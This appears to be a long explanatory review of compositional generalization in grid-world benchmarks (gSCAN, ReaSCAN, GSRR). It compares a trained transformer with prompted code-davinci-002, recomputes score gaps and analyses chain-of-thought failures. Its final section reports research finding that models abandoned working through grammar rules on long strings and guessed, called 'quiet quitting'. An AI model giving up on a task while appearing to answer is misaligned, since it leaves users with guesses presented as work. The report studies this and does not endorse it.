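One layer was also enough for words like "small", even though their meaning depends on the other objects. The network again scored 100% on every split when commands also contained a size. In the trained network, the match with "big" rises with the object's size, so a square of size 4 scores above an otherwise identical square of size 1. The largest object that fits the rest of the description gets the highest score, so the network needs no cutoff for what counts as big. The faulty program from code-davinci-002 used a fixed size limit instead of comparing objects in this way.

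### Why a relation needs a second layer

In the hardest version of RefEx, the command relates two objects, for example "the red square of the same size as the blue circle". A one-layer network scored 31.9% and a two-layer network scored 99.4%.

The formula for L_i shows why one layer isn't enough. A cell's score is a sum of terms, and the match value behind each term depends only on that cell and one other token. One layer can compare the red square's cell with the word "blue" and with the cell that holds the blue circle. But the score also needs to reflect whether that other cell is the one the command describes, which requires comparing that cell with the words. The layer makes both comparisons at the same time, so it can't use the result of one in the other. With two layers, the first can mark the cell that matches "blue circle", and the second can compare each red square with the marked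 cell.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) describes the same limit in general terms: standard attention captures only interactions between pairs of tokens, while compositional tasks require reasoning about three or more at once. The one-layer network still scores 31.9%, far above the 3% expected from picking one of 36 cells at random, presumably because it can find the objects that match the first half of the command and then guess among them.

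Sikarwar and colleagues then tested these stripped-down networks on finding the target in ReaSCAN, where a command can describe up to three objects. If each layer handles one description, three layers should be enough, and on most splits accuracy did stop rising after three.

### Where small networks fail

GroCoT does very well on gSCAN when only the object is new, scoring at least 99.8% on yellow squares, red squares, small circles of an unfamiliar size, and heavy squares that it has pulled but never pushed. It scores 0.0% on splits D and G and 22.9% on split H. All three require a new sequence of actions. *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) calls this productive generalization, as opposed to inductive generalization, where the network has to produce a familiar output for a new input.

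In split D, the target is south-west of the agent, a direction that never occurs in training. The agent always starts facing east, and the training examples always go sideways first and then up or down:

| Target | Actions |
|---|---|
| North-east | walk, turn left, walk |
| South-east | walk, turn right, walk |
| North-west | turn left twice, walk, turn right, walk |
| South-west (held out) | turn left twice, walk, turn left, walk |

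The south-west route contains only familiar actions, but no training example has a third left turn at that point. Qiu and colleagues found that their network stopped in the correct row or the correct column in about 78% of cases, but never in the correct cell. Ruis and colleagues had already seen from the attention weights of an older network that it focused on the correct cell but didn't reach it.

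Split G tests "cautiously", which means turning left, right, right and left before each step, and which appears in only one training example. This is closer to learning a new word than to combining two known ones. Even with fifty examples, Ruis and colleagues' network reached only 4.6% accuracy. Split H combines "pull" with "while spinning", which each appear in more than 66,000 training examples but never together. Qiu and colleagues' network usually reached the right cell on G (98%) and H (88%), but its movements were wrong.

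Three very different networks got oddly similar H scores. Ruis and colleagues' network got 22.7%, Qiu and colleagues' got 22.2%, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi's got 23.9%. Perhaps in about a fifth of the cases something blocks the object, so the agent never has to pull it and the familiar spinning is enough. None of these papers tests this.

Telling GroCoT where the target was, which solved ReaSCAN, didn't help on D or G and barely changed its score on H (23.4%). That leaves the part of the network that writes out the actions as the remaining explanation. *Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) tested this part on D. It used the same kind of network as Ruis and colleagues, but updated the grid after every action and had the network read it again. Once the agent has walked far enough west, the target is due south, a situation the network has seen in training. The network also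 had to be trained on grids in which the agent started facing in random directions. With both changes, the score on D rose from 0% to 43.6%.

If anything, that figure is too low, because exact match counts an unusual but valid route as wrong. On simple walking commands, the agent reached the target 86% of the time. A control network that saw all the intermediate grids in training, but had to write out the whole sequence at once, scored 0.3%. So the gain came from re-reading the grid, not from the extra variety in the training data.

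The method left G at zero and H at 22%. One likely reason is that a full spin leaves the agent facing the same way as before, so the updated grid doesn't show whether the agent has already spun.

Spilsbury and colleagues used a different method to raise accuracy on H to 80%. For each test command, their system generated similar commands for the same grid, solved them with an ordinary trained transformer, and gave the solved cases to a second transformer as demonstrations. They also shuffled the action codes at every training step, so the second transformer had to infer each code's meaning from the demonstrations. Without the shuffling, accuracy stayed at 18%.

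Even with shuffling, the system scored only 3% on D and 0% on G. Spilsbury and colleagues' explanation is that shuffling the codes can turn a pushing sequence into the one needed for pulling while spinning, but can turn very few training sequences into those needed for D (6%) or G (0.0001%). This explanation fits G better than D, since 6% of the training set is about 22,000 examples. The demonstrations may be the bigger problem on D, because only 24% of them were correct, compared with 56% on H. But even hand-picked correct demonstrations raised the score on D to only 50%.

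### What the architecture and the training data contribute

The clearest evidence that the architecture matters comes from Qiu and colleagues, who removed the cross-attention between words and cells from their network. Its score on random gSCAN cases fell only from 99.95% to 96.7%, but its score on red squares fell from 99% to 32%. Without cross-attention, the network could still learn the training combinations but could no longer recombine their parts. On GSRR's two direction splits, however, removing cross-attention raised the scores from 59% to 86% and from 50% to 87%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the full network had overfitted to the directions it saw in training. Cross-attention doesn't always cause this problem, since GroCoT uses it and does well on both splits.

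The amount of training data matters. Qiu and colleagues' network began to fail on most splits with less than about 40% of gSCAN's 360,000 training examples, which is a lot of data for a language of 18 words. Removing three of the words did not help much, because the network then needed more than 80% of the remaining 110,000 examples.

The choice of training examples also matters. In RefEx, the network at first did worse on green squares, which it had seen only as background objects, than on red circles, which it had never seen. It had apparently learned that a green square is never the answer. When Sikarwar and colleagues removed about three quarters of the green squares from the training grids, the score rose to 100%. Similarly, in ReaSCAN, a network trained on 200,000 examples with no red squares in the background beat one trained on the full set of about 500,000.

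*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the training data more systematically on another task. Small transformers applied chains of simple functions to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. Accuracy on unseen chains fell steadily as the functions appeared in positions where training had rarely put them. Networks that gave only the final answer got 70% of the unseen chains right when every one had the same overall effect as some training chain, and 4% when none did.

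By that standard, "red square" is only mildly novel, since the words are in their usual places and the command calls for a familiar kind of walk. A target to the south-west is more novel because the output itself is new. Pruthi and colleagues tested only functions applied one after another and leave open whether the results extend to nested structures, so the parallel with grid worlds is suggestive at best.

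Attention lets the model compare objects with words, and its layers let later comparisons build on earlier ones. The training data determine which comparisons the model learns, and whether it instead learns a shortcut like "never choose a red square". Code-davinci-002 is also a transformer, and a far larger one, so it probably didn't score low because it lacked such a mechanism. A more obvious difference is how many examples of this task each model had received.

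## Is the comparison between prompted and trained models fair?

Zhang and colleagues compared prompting to GroCoT using their own scores for code-davinci-002 and the GroCoT scores that Sikarwar and colleagues had published a year earlier. The two sets come from different tasks, with different amounts of help, and in one case from averages over different splits. Two corrections need only simple arithmetic, and they change GroCoT's lead over program-of-thought (PoT) prompting from 8.8 points to 6.5 on ReaSCAN and from 13.5 points to 14.7 on GSRR. The other differences are harder to quantify, and some favour prompting while others favour GroCoT.

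### Two readings of the nested commands in C2

Both GroCoT and PoT did worst on C2, the split with a relative clause inside another. One of its commands asks for a red square "that is in the same row as the blue cylinder" and continues "that is in the same column as a green circle". An English speaker will normally take this as nested: the green circle identifies the cylinder, and the cylinder identifies the square. There is also a flat reading, in which both clauses describe the square. If x is the red square, y the blue cylinder and z the green circle, the readings differ in a single letter:

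```
nested:  row(x) = row(y)   and   column(y) = column(z)
flat:    row(x) = row(y)   and   column(x) = column(z)
```

Here is a small grid, made up for illustration, where that letter changes the answer:

| Object | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Red square A | 2 | 1 |
| Blue cylinder | 2 | 4 |
| Red square B | 3 | 4 |
| Blue cylinder | 3 | 6 |
| Green circle | 5 | 4 |

On the nested reading, the target is square A, because only the cylinder in row 2 shares a column with the green circle. On the flat reading, the target is square B, which has a blue cylinder in its row and the green circle in its column.

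A network that starts with no English can learn which reading is right only from the training commands, and they don't contain the answer. The grammar behind *ReaSCAN* allows deeper nesting, but the training commands stop at one "that is" followed by at most one "and". Sikarwar and colleagues illustrate the problem by replacing the two connectives with nonsense words, "tafyo" for "that is" and "axyo" for "and". This gives commands like "the red square tafyo in the same row as the blue cylinder axyo in the same column as a green circle". Both words attach the clause on their right to the red square.

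So two rules for "that is" fit every training command. Its clause could attach to the noun just before it or to the first noun in the command. In training these are always the same noun, so the rules give the same result until the C2 test.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) had already formally defined a fair test in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They treat the meaning of a sentence as a tree of functions, each working on the outputs of the functions below it. A training set is fair if it includes every input each function could receive, because a learner that only memorized each function's outputs for those inputs would then get every test case right. In their small example, four of eight sentences of propositional logic are enough to train on, because they include all four pairs of truth values for "implies" and both inputs for "not".

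The A splits seem to pass this standard. To find a yellow square, a network must judge whether an object is yellow, whether it is square, and whether it is both, and it sees every outcome of those judgments in other commands. C2 has a more basic problem. Geiger and colleagues give their learner the tree, but a network trained on ReaSCAN must infer it from the words, and two different trees fit them.

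GroCoT appears to have settled on the flat reading. Sikarwar and colleagues replaced the second "that is" with "and" in every C2 command, which makes the flat reading correct. GroCoT gave the same answer to the original and altered commands 93% of the time, and got 99% of the altered commands right. On the other six splits, they replaced every "and" with "that is". The answers stayed the same 93.5% of the time on average, but only 72.8% of the time on C1, where commands have three clauses.

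GroCoT followed the flat reading almost everywhere and still scored 27.3% on C2, so the two readings must lead to the same actions in at least roughly a fifth of cases. A program that always took the flat reading should score about that much, well above PoT's 4.8%.

To find out whether the network could learn nesting, Sikarwar and colleagues built a repaired test, C2-deeper. They trained on 100,000 of the ordinary commands plus 6,000 from C2, which is enough for a model to learn the difference between "that is" and "and". Then they tested on 4,500 new commands with a third level of nesting, such as a square located by a cylinder, located by a circle, located by another square. Their best model got 85.6% right. C2-deeper and C2 contain different commands, so the two scores don't measure improvement on the same cases. But the result makes it hard to blame the architecture for the 27.3% on C2.

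The objection doesn't fully apply to the language model. Code-davinci-002's demonstrations showed no nesting either, but unlike GroCoT, it had another source for the rule: it had been trained on a great deal of English, where "that is" usually describes the nearest noun. C2 was therefore a reasonable test for it, and dropping C2 is fair to GroCoT but rather generous to PoT.

### Recomputing the averages

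Without C2, PoT averages 84.8% on ReaSCAN and GroCoT averages 91.3%. The other prompting methods gain much less, because they did not score unusually low on C2. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting rises from 28.4% to 30.6%, so GroCoT's lead over it grows from 54 points to 61.

Sikarwar and colleagues suspect that C1 has a flaw like C2's, although they couldn't identify it. Excluding C1 as well would favor GroCoT in the comparison, since PoT scored higher on that split.

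The GSRR averages need a different correction, because only the prompting averages include the random split S1. PoT scored 91.0% on S1, one of its better results, so including that split raised its average slightly. Over S2 to S6, PoT averages 84.1%.

| Average | PoT | GroCoT | GroCoT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaSCAN, all seven splits | 73.4 | 82.2 | 8.8 |
| ReaSCAN without C2 | 84.8 | 91.3 | 6.5 |
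| ReaSCAN without C1 and C2 | 85.9 | 94.3 | 8.4 |
| ReaSCAN, splits weighted by size | 87.7 | 91.0 | 3.3 |
| GSRR as published | 85.3 | 98.8 | 13.5 |
| GSRR, S2 to S6 for both | 84.1 | 98.8 | 14.7 |

The row with weighted splits is there because counting every split equally is only one way to average them. In the original dataset, A2 has 81,349 test cases and B2 has 6,660, so weighting by size lets A2, where the two are level, dominate the result. Neither weighting is more correct, but the lead can be 3 points or 9 depending on the weights, so it is not a very precise measurement.

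### Three demonstrations against half a million examples

GroCoT trained for 64 hours on about 500,000 ReaSCAN examples, while the PoT prompt contained three. Qiu and colleagues found current networks "surprisingly data inefficient" on gSCAN, whose commands are very limited in scope, so GroCoT would presumably have learned almost nothing from three examples. But the language model had been trained on a huge amount of text before it saw the prompt, and there is no obvious way to measure the two kinds of preparation on the same scale.

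Whether the comparison is fair depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues asked if in-context learning is consistently better than training a small model. For someone choosing between the two, the difference in the number of examples is part of the answer, because they could train a network if they had half a million labelled examples but would have to prompt if they had only three. The difference matters much more if we want to conclude that the language model can't combine familiar parts, because a low score could also mean that the prompt left something out.

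A prompt with only three demonstrations could easily leave out information the model needs. ReaSCAN has six relations: same row, column, colour, shape and size, and "inside of". With two clauses each, the demonstrations could show every relation once, but only if someone chose them for that purpose. The model would have to use its knowledge of English to fill in anything missing, including conventions that English doesn't settle, such as which cells a box covers.

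The two models also did different tasks. The language model only had to pick an object, while GroCoT had to produce the whole action sequence. Guessing succeeds much more often in the first task. Picking one of 13 objects at random is right about 8% of the time, whereas a baseline in *ReaSCAN* that generated random actions of the right length scored about 0.1%.

Having to navigate as well as find the target seems to have lowered GroCoT's score only a little, though, since it navigated almost perfectly once it knew the target. The simple layer that read the target off the frozen network was also wrong in 88.3% of GroCoT's failures. Counting the other failures as correct gives a rough estimate of how GroCoT would score on the target alone. This would raise its ReaSCAN average by one or two points. So this objection is valid, but correcting for it widens the gap slightly. Kamali and colleagues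 also left navigation out, as Zhang and colleagues had, when they later tested their own system on ReaSCAN.

GroCoT had an advantage that a strict test would not allow, because its validation set included a few examples from each held-out split. Sikarwar and colleagues never trained the network on those examples, but they used them to choose among three learning rates and two batch sizes, and to pick the version to report. Zhang and colleagues describe no similar selection for their prompts.

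The size of this advantage is unknown. The network in the experiment with "and" and "that is" scored 88.7% on A2, while the published GroCoT average is 93.1%. If these are runs of the same design, as they appear to be, one run's score on a single split can differ from the average by about four points, so selection could help somewhat.

### What counts as unseen after pretraining

ReaSCAN's designers could control which phrases a network had seen only if it was trained on ReaSCAN alone. The training text for code-davinci-002 must have included "red square" and "small cylinder", so the A splits are probably not out-of-distribution for that model.

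*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on compositionality, separates two kinds of learning in a language model. An outer loop adjusts the weights during training, and an inner loop picks up a task from the prompt. A combination left out of the prompt is new to the inner loop, but the outer loop has probably practised similar problems many times, so in that sense the test isn't new. On this view, a model that passes may have learned during training how to combine things in context, which is a useful ability but a different one from generalizing beyond its training data.

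Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, found direct evidence that earlier exposure inflates scores. They replaced words in three language benchmarks with random strings and trained models on the altered versions. The pretrained models, T5 and BART, scored much lower than with ordinary words. Networks trained from scratch did about as well as before, as expected, since they start with no knowledge of any word.

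Something similar seems to happen with images. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They built a synthetic dataset so that they knew which pairings of objects and attributes the model had trained on. Accuracy fell steadily from pairings it had fully seen to those it had not seen at all. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on code-davinci-002, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data.

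Exposure to a benchmark's words can't be the whole benefit of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, took models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on program code, and trained them further on SCAN and on COGS, a benchmark that translates English sentences into logical formulas. They generalized significantly better than models trained from scratch, even though both benchmarks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalization worse.

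Pretraining also does not guarantee success. On the SCAN split that tests new uses of "jump", Sun and colleagues found that T5 scored 95.0% and BART scored 0.4%, although the pretraining data for both models surely included the word.

One way to get a clean test is to control all of the model's training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so a typo would be new to the model. Researchers can't do this with a commercial model, but they can change the words in the test instead.

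### Random letters and made-up words

Zhang and colleagues did this on P1 to P3, replacing the ordinary words with random four-letter strings. The table shows the resulting scores, with the change from ordinary words in brackets.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.6 (−11.0) | 17.2 (−11.0) | 14.0 (−6.0) |
| Few-shot | 68.8 (−9.2) | 28.6 (−5.0) | 20.4 (−1.6) |
| CoT | 97.6 (+1.8) | 37.4 (−6.4) | 21.0 (+2.0) |
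| PoT | 94.4 (−5.6) | 88.4 (−10.0) | 81.2 (−16.6) |

They see a similar trend with and without real words, and conclude on their conference poster that the ability comes from combining patterns and does not rest solely on meanings learned in pretraining. That conclusion seems right, since PoT still solved four in five of the hardest cases, but "similar" understates the change for PoT. Its accuracy fell about two points between P1 and P3 with ordinary words, and thirteen with random strings. On P3, its errors rose from 11 in 500 cases with ordinary words to 94 with random strings.

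The test's bigger limitation is that P1 to P3 hold nothing out. Zhang and colleagues didn't run random strings on any of the out-of-distribution splits, where overlap with pretraining was the original worry. Even so, most pairs of random strings in the test were new to the model, because ReaSCAN's four colours and five shape words make 20 pairs, and three demonstrations that name at most three objects each can show no more than nine of them. But the test doesn't cover new pairs of relations (B2) or new sentence structures (C1 and C2).

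It's also unclear how much the model had to understand. If a command contains the same string as the object list, a program can find the object by comparing strings, even if the model doesn't know what the string means. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the strings matched, or whether they also replaced the words for relations. If they replaced the relation words, that might explain why PoT's losses grew with each clause.

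Sikarwar and colleagues had tried a harder version in 2022, as part of the small trial in which Codex located 19 of 20 objects (95%) with ordinary words. They kept 30 solved examples in the prompt and the commands in English, but wrote the grid in made-up words. To find "the red circle", for example, the model had to locate the cell marked "dax qon". It could work out the vocabulary from the solved examples. If a blue square is in the cell marked "lug wub" and a green square is in one marked "wif wub", then "wub" must mean square.

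Codex got 25% right, and GPT-3 got 30%. The example grid that Sikarwar and colleagues print has seven objects, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. They then added chains of thought that spelled out the translation, such as "blue means lug", which they admit could count as cheating. With these, Codex got back up to 70%, but GPT-3 got only 25%. Codex's earlier 25% is only five correct answers out of 20, so its true rate could be anywhere between about 10% and 50%. Still, the drop from 19 correct answers to five is too large to be chance.

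The failure here may be in learning words rather than in composition. The model had to learn six new words from examples before it could combine any of them, and the chain of thought that helped Codex did so by supplying their meanings. This is still closer to what GroCoT had to do, because GroCoT also started without knowing what "red" means, although it had 500,000 examples to learn from and Codex had only 30.

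Random strings should make no difference to GroCoT, given what Sun and colleagues found for networks trained from scratch. A comparison in which neither side knew the words beforehand would therefore widen the gap, though by how much is a guess. If the held-out splits have the same mix of clauses as ReaSCAN's random test set, and PoT loses as much on them as it did on P1 to P3, PoT's score would drop by about 12 points, and GroCoT's lead without C2 would grow from 6.5 points to around 19.

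### How much of the gap survives

With ordinary words and without C2, PoT's deficit on ReaSCAN comes almost entirely from B1 and B2. On GSRR, two thirds of the deficit comes from the direction splits, S5 and S6. So on ReaSCAN, PoT mostly matched the trained network at finding an object with an unfamiliar pair of attributes, though it already knew the words. This is the ability named in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper.

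Part of the remaining gap may come from the prompt. More demonstrations, chosen to cover every relation, might have closed the gap on B2, and a nested demonstration might have fixed the failure on C2. GroCoT's validation set also somewhat inflates its lead. However, the language model was scored only on the target and could use English it already knew, both of which make that lead look smaller. Only the effect of the scoring can be estimated from the published results, and it is small.

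For the methods that answer in words, none of these corrections comes close to explaining a 60-point gap. Closing it would take a much better prompt or a better model.

The ranking might also differ on other tests. Sun and colleagues compared six kinds of model on 18 splits of four compositional benchmarks, and measured the correlation between the model rankings for each pair of splits. The average was 0.22, where 1 means the same order, and only 10 of 153 pairs reached 0.7. None of the four benchmarks is a grid world, and all the models were trained or fine-tuned on the task, so this is only indirect evidence about prompting. But it suggests that a lead of a few points on ReaSCAN is weak evidence of which approach would do better on a different benchmark.

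## Do errors pile up over the reasoning steps, or is the sentence misread?

Two large failures of code-davinci-002 remain after correcting the comparison with GroCoT. Under chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, its score fell from 95.8% on commands with no relative clause to 19.0% on commands with two. Under program-of-thought (PoT) prompting, it scored 4.8% on C2, where one clause sits inside another. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first failure to small errors that accumulate over a chain of steps, and the second to the model losing track of the sentence when it has to reason in one pass. Arithmetic rules out the simplest version of the first explanation. The second is more plausible, but it is an inference, because almost none of the faulty programs are public.

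### What accumulating errors would predict

Suppose each step in a chain succeeds with probability p, and the answer is right only if every step is right. If the errors are independent, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability

```
P = p^k
```

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) lists both assumptions as conditions of a formal proof. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for k, the number of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that gets 90% of its steps right therefore has an even chance of finishing about 7 steps, and one that gets 99% right has an even chance of finishing about 69.

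The P1 commands give a value for p because each describes a single object, which CoT found 95.8% of the time. P2 commands describe two objects and P3 commands three, so the simplest count is one step per object. The table applies the formula to CoT, and also to PoT when random letters replaced the ordinary words.

| Test set | Steps | CoT, predicted | CoT, actual | PoT with random letters, predicted | PoT with random letters, actual |
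|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | (95.8) | 95.8 | (94.4) | 94.4 |
| P2 | 2 | 91.8 | 43.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| P3 | 3 | 87.9 | 19.0 | 84.1 | 81.2 |

The formula predicts PoT scores to within three points. Each extra object adds a line or two of code and another chance of error, as the formula assumes. For CoT, its predictions are too high by 48 points on P2 and 69 on P3. Counting each relation as a separate step gives five steps on P3 and a prediction of 80.7%, which is still far too high. To match the actual scores, a P2 command would need about 19 times as many steps as a P1 command, and a P3 command about 39 times as many.

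Correlated errors couldn't produce the fall either. Five steps that each fail 4.2% of the time can ruin at most 21% of chains, and they reach 21% only if no two errors occur in the same chain.

Sinha and colleagues showed that earlier errors lead language models to make more errors later. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. When the experimenters planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, and larger models were just as susceptible.

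This effect can't explain CoT's fall, though. It raises the error rate only in chains that already contain an error, so it doesn't reduce the number of error-free chains. In the grid task, a chain with an error has usually lost the target anyway.

### One weak step

The remaining possibility is that P2 and P3 contain a step much harder than any in P1, and checking a relation is the obvious candidate. If CoT matched descriptions to objects as reliably as in P1, its scores imply that it got the relation right 48% of the time in P2 and 46% in P3. A single weak step therefore accounts for both scores. The true rate was probably lower, because this estimate counts lucky guesses as successes.

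Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that this is the normal case. They claim that the reliability of a long output depends on a handful of decision points, and that average accuracy per token is a poor guide to it.

It's less clear why the relation step was so weak. The model could interpret the relations correctly, because the programs it wrote got 98.4% of P2 commands right. When it reasons in words, however, it has to compare the position of every candidate with that of every object the clause might describe, and it may well have skipped some of those comparisons.

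The grids also make a partial check likely to fail. In *ReaSCAN*, the generator adds some decoys that satisfy one clause but not the other, and others that would be the target if a reader swapped two descriptions. An older trained network scored 52.8% on two-clause commands with these decoys and 89.8% when random objects replaced them. The same reasoning mistake is much more likely to produce a wrong answer when the grid contains an object that fits the mistaken reading.

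Guessing probably contributed to the last part of CoT's decline. CoT removed 80% of the errors that zero-shot prompting made on P1, 22% of those on P2 and none on P3, where it scored one point lower than zero-shot. The worked steps had stopped helping by the second clause. The model may have named a plausible object once it lost track, which would be much like answering with no examples.

### Why C2 looks like a misreading

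Putting P3 next to C2 shows how differently PoT failed.

| Method | P3: two clauses joined by "and" | C2: one clause inside another |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Few-shot | 22.0 | 20.6 |
| CoT | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| PoT | 97.8 | 4.8 |

The methods that answer in words scored about the same on P3 and C2, since they had already lost track of the relations on P3 and their scores had little room to fall. PoT scored 93 points lower on C2 than on P3, even though C2 should be easier to execute. For C2, *ReaSCAN* allows only the relations "same row as" and "same column as", which only require comparing two numbers. A C2 program also needs about as many filters as a P3 program, so random coding mistakes should lower both scores by about the same amount.

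The most likely explanation is that most of the programs encoded the same wrong structure, for example by applying both clauses to the target. This is an inference from the scores, and it doesn't fully explain them. GroCoT still scored 27.3% with the same misreading, so some of PoT's programs must have failed in another way. A program can return an empty list when no object meets all of its conditions, which counts as wrong, whereas a model answering in words will nearly always name an object. That difference could be enough to put PoT below the zero-shot score.

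PoT's score on C1 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. PoT lost only about two points between P1 and P3, so a third clause of the same kind should have left it at around 97%, but it scored 79.6%. A structure missing from the demonstrations seems to have lowered its score even though that structure only extended a familiar pattern.

Repeated sampling would be an easy way to tell random slips from a consistent misreading. Arbuzov and colleagues report that models' errors at the important points vary from one sample to the next, which is why a majority vote over several answers recovers so much accuracy. A vote over several programs should raise the C2 score if random slips caused the failures, but would leave it near 5% if the model misread the sentence the same way each time. Zhang and colleagues report no such vote.

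### Finding a rule and applying it

Later work on newer models separates these two sources of error more cleanly. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to GPT-4o, on nine datasets with 8,594 test cases. Each prompt showed input-output pairs that followed an unstated rule, and the model had to produce the output for a new input. On average, the models scored 5.1 points higher when they answered directly than when they were asked to reason first (CoT), a relative gain of 20%.

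Of the nine datasets, SCAN, COGS and MiniSCAN test composition. MiniSCAN is a smaller relative of SCAN with made-up words, where one word might mean "repeat the previous item three times" and another "swap the items on either side". The scores below are averages over all 16 models.

| Dataset | Direct answer | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 62.8 | 60.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 20.9 | 17.2 |
| COGS | 19.7 | 14.9 |

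GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the set from the same generation as code-davinci-002, gained 3.4 points from CoT on SCAN but lost 4.7 on MiniSCAN, where it scored only 6.1% without CoT.

The study differs from the grid-world test in two ways. Its demonstrations contained no reasoning steps, unlike those in the 2023 CoT prompts. The model also had to infer the rule, whereas the grid-world prompts mostly used words whose meanings the model had already learned.

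Zheng and colleagues ran several experiments to find the cause. In the first, models had to write filler before answering, either Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown from a number. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, so distance between the demonstrations and the answer does some harm by itself. When the researchers moved a model's own reasoning ahead of the demonstrations, accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of direct answers. On two datasets, COGS and a set of small grid puzzles called MiniARC, models were more accurate with filler than with real reasoning. So distance can't be the whole problem, and the reasoning itself must have misled the models.

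In a further experiment, six models did consistently worse at working out the rule from the examples than at applying the correct rule when the prompt supplied it. On MiniSCAN, they did both correctly in only 5.3% of cases, but their CoT answers were right in 16.7%, so many of the right answers must have followed a wrong explanation.

In one published example, the hidden rule was to return everything after the first zero in a list. Llama-3.1-405B wrote a program for a different, more complicated rule, which would have returned 89, 21, 53 and 40, but then gave the correct answer, 53, 40 and 93. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a CoT answer combines the written reasoning with an unwritten process like the one behind a direct answer, and that the written reasoning is often the weaker part. Among the MiniSCAN cases that CoT got right, those where only the unwritten process worked were 3.6 times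 as common as those where only the written reasoning did.

The size of the CoT penalty depends on what counts as a direct answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared requesting a direct answer with forcing one by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. CoT improved the most accurate of the 36 models by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. Zheng and colleagues only requested direct answers, in a fixed format with no explanation. If some models reasoned anyway, their comparison was partly between two kinds of reasoning.

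*MatheMagic* (2025) also supports the distinction between finding a rule and applying it. Models solved maths questions under altered rules, given either in words or only through examples. Most did better with the stated rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no stated rule. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 87.7% from the examples and 83.7% from the rule, so the weakness is not permanent.

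Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in games with hidden rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified the rule 55% to 65% of the time, and models trained to reason at length did so less than 25% of the time. Their mathematical account of this connects the two explanations for the 2023 failures. It treats reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief, with e_k as the error left after step k:

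```
e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_(k−1) − γ_k ε_k
```

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model moves its belief at each step, and ε is random noise in the answer to the current sub-question. The term α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the sub-question targets the model's remaining error. If α is positive, each step shrinks the old error. If α is zero or negative, the bracket is 1 or more, so the old error persists or grows however carefully the model answers. A model that has misread a command generates the wrong sub-questions, so under this equation longer reasoning won't correct the error. The equation is an idealization, and nobody has fitted it to the grid-world data.

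### Giving up on long problems

A model can also fail by not doing the steps at all. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, designed a test in which the prompt states every rule, so there is no hidden pattern to find. Each prompt contains a grammar, meaning a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and one string. The model has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string. A very small grammar looks like this:

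```
S → X Y      X → P Q      Y → Q P
P → a        Q → b
```

Starting from S and replacing the capital letters according to the rules gives "a b b a", so the answer for that string is yes. For "b a a b" it is no. Each rule is trivial, but it is hard to work out which ones to combine and in what order.

The benchmark has 200 randomly generated grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The researchers tested eight models and ran the OpenAI ones in April and May 2025. Guessing would score 50%.

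| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 |

Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy dropped quickly as strings got longer, usually between 5 and 15 symbols, and all eight models were at or near chance on the largest grammars.

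The standard method for this problem takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the string's length, so a model that keeps applying it should write far more for a long string than for a short one. Instead, the models' reasoning was longest on short strings, at about a tenth of the allowed length, and then got shorter as the strings got longer.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort responses from the GPT-4.1 family, whose reasoning is visible, into those that worked through the rules and those that relied on guesswork, such as judging a string by its length. GPT-5 agreed with human judges on 83% of a sample of 62 responses. The share that worked through the rules peaked on very short strings and then fell quickly as strings got longer. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same curve, so the researchers infer that these models also switched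 to guessing. Petty and colleagues call this switch "quiet quitting".

In other failures, some models chose a valid method and then made a mistake partway through, as the accumulation account would predict, though Petty and colleagues don't know how often this happened. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the same mixture of failures on problems that became more tedious but not harder. Errors built up over many small steps, and models sometimes made an educated guess when they could have computed the answer.

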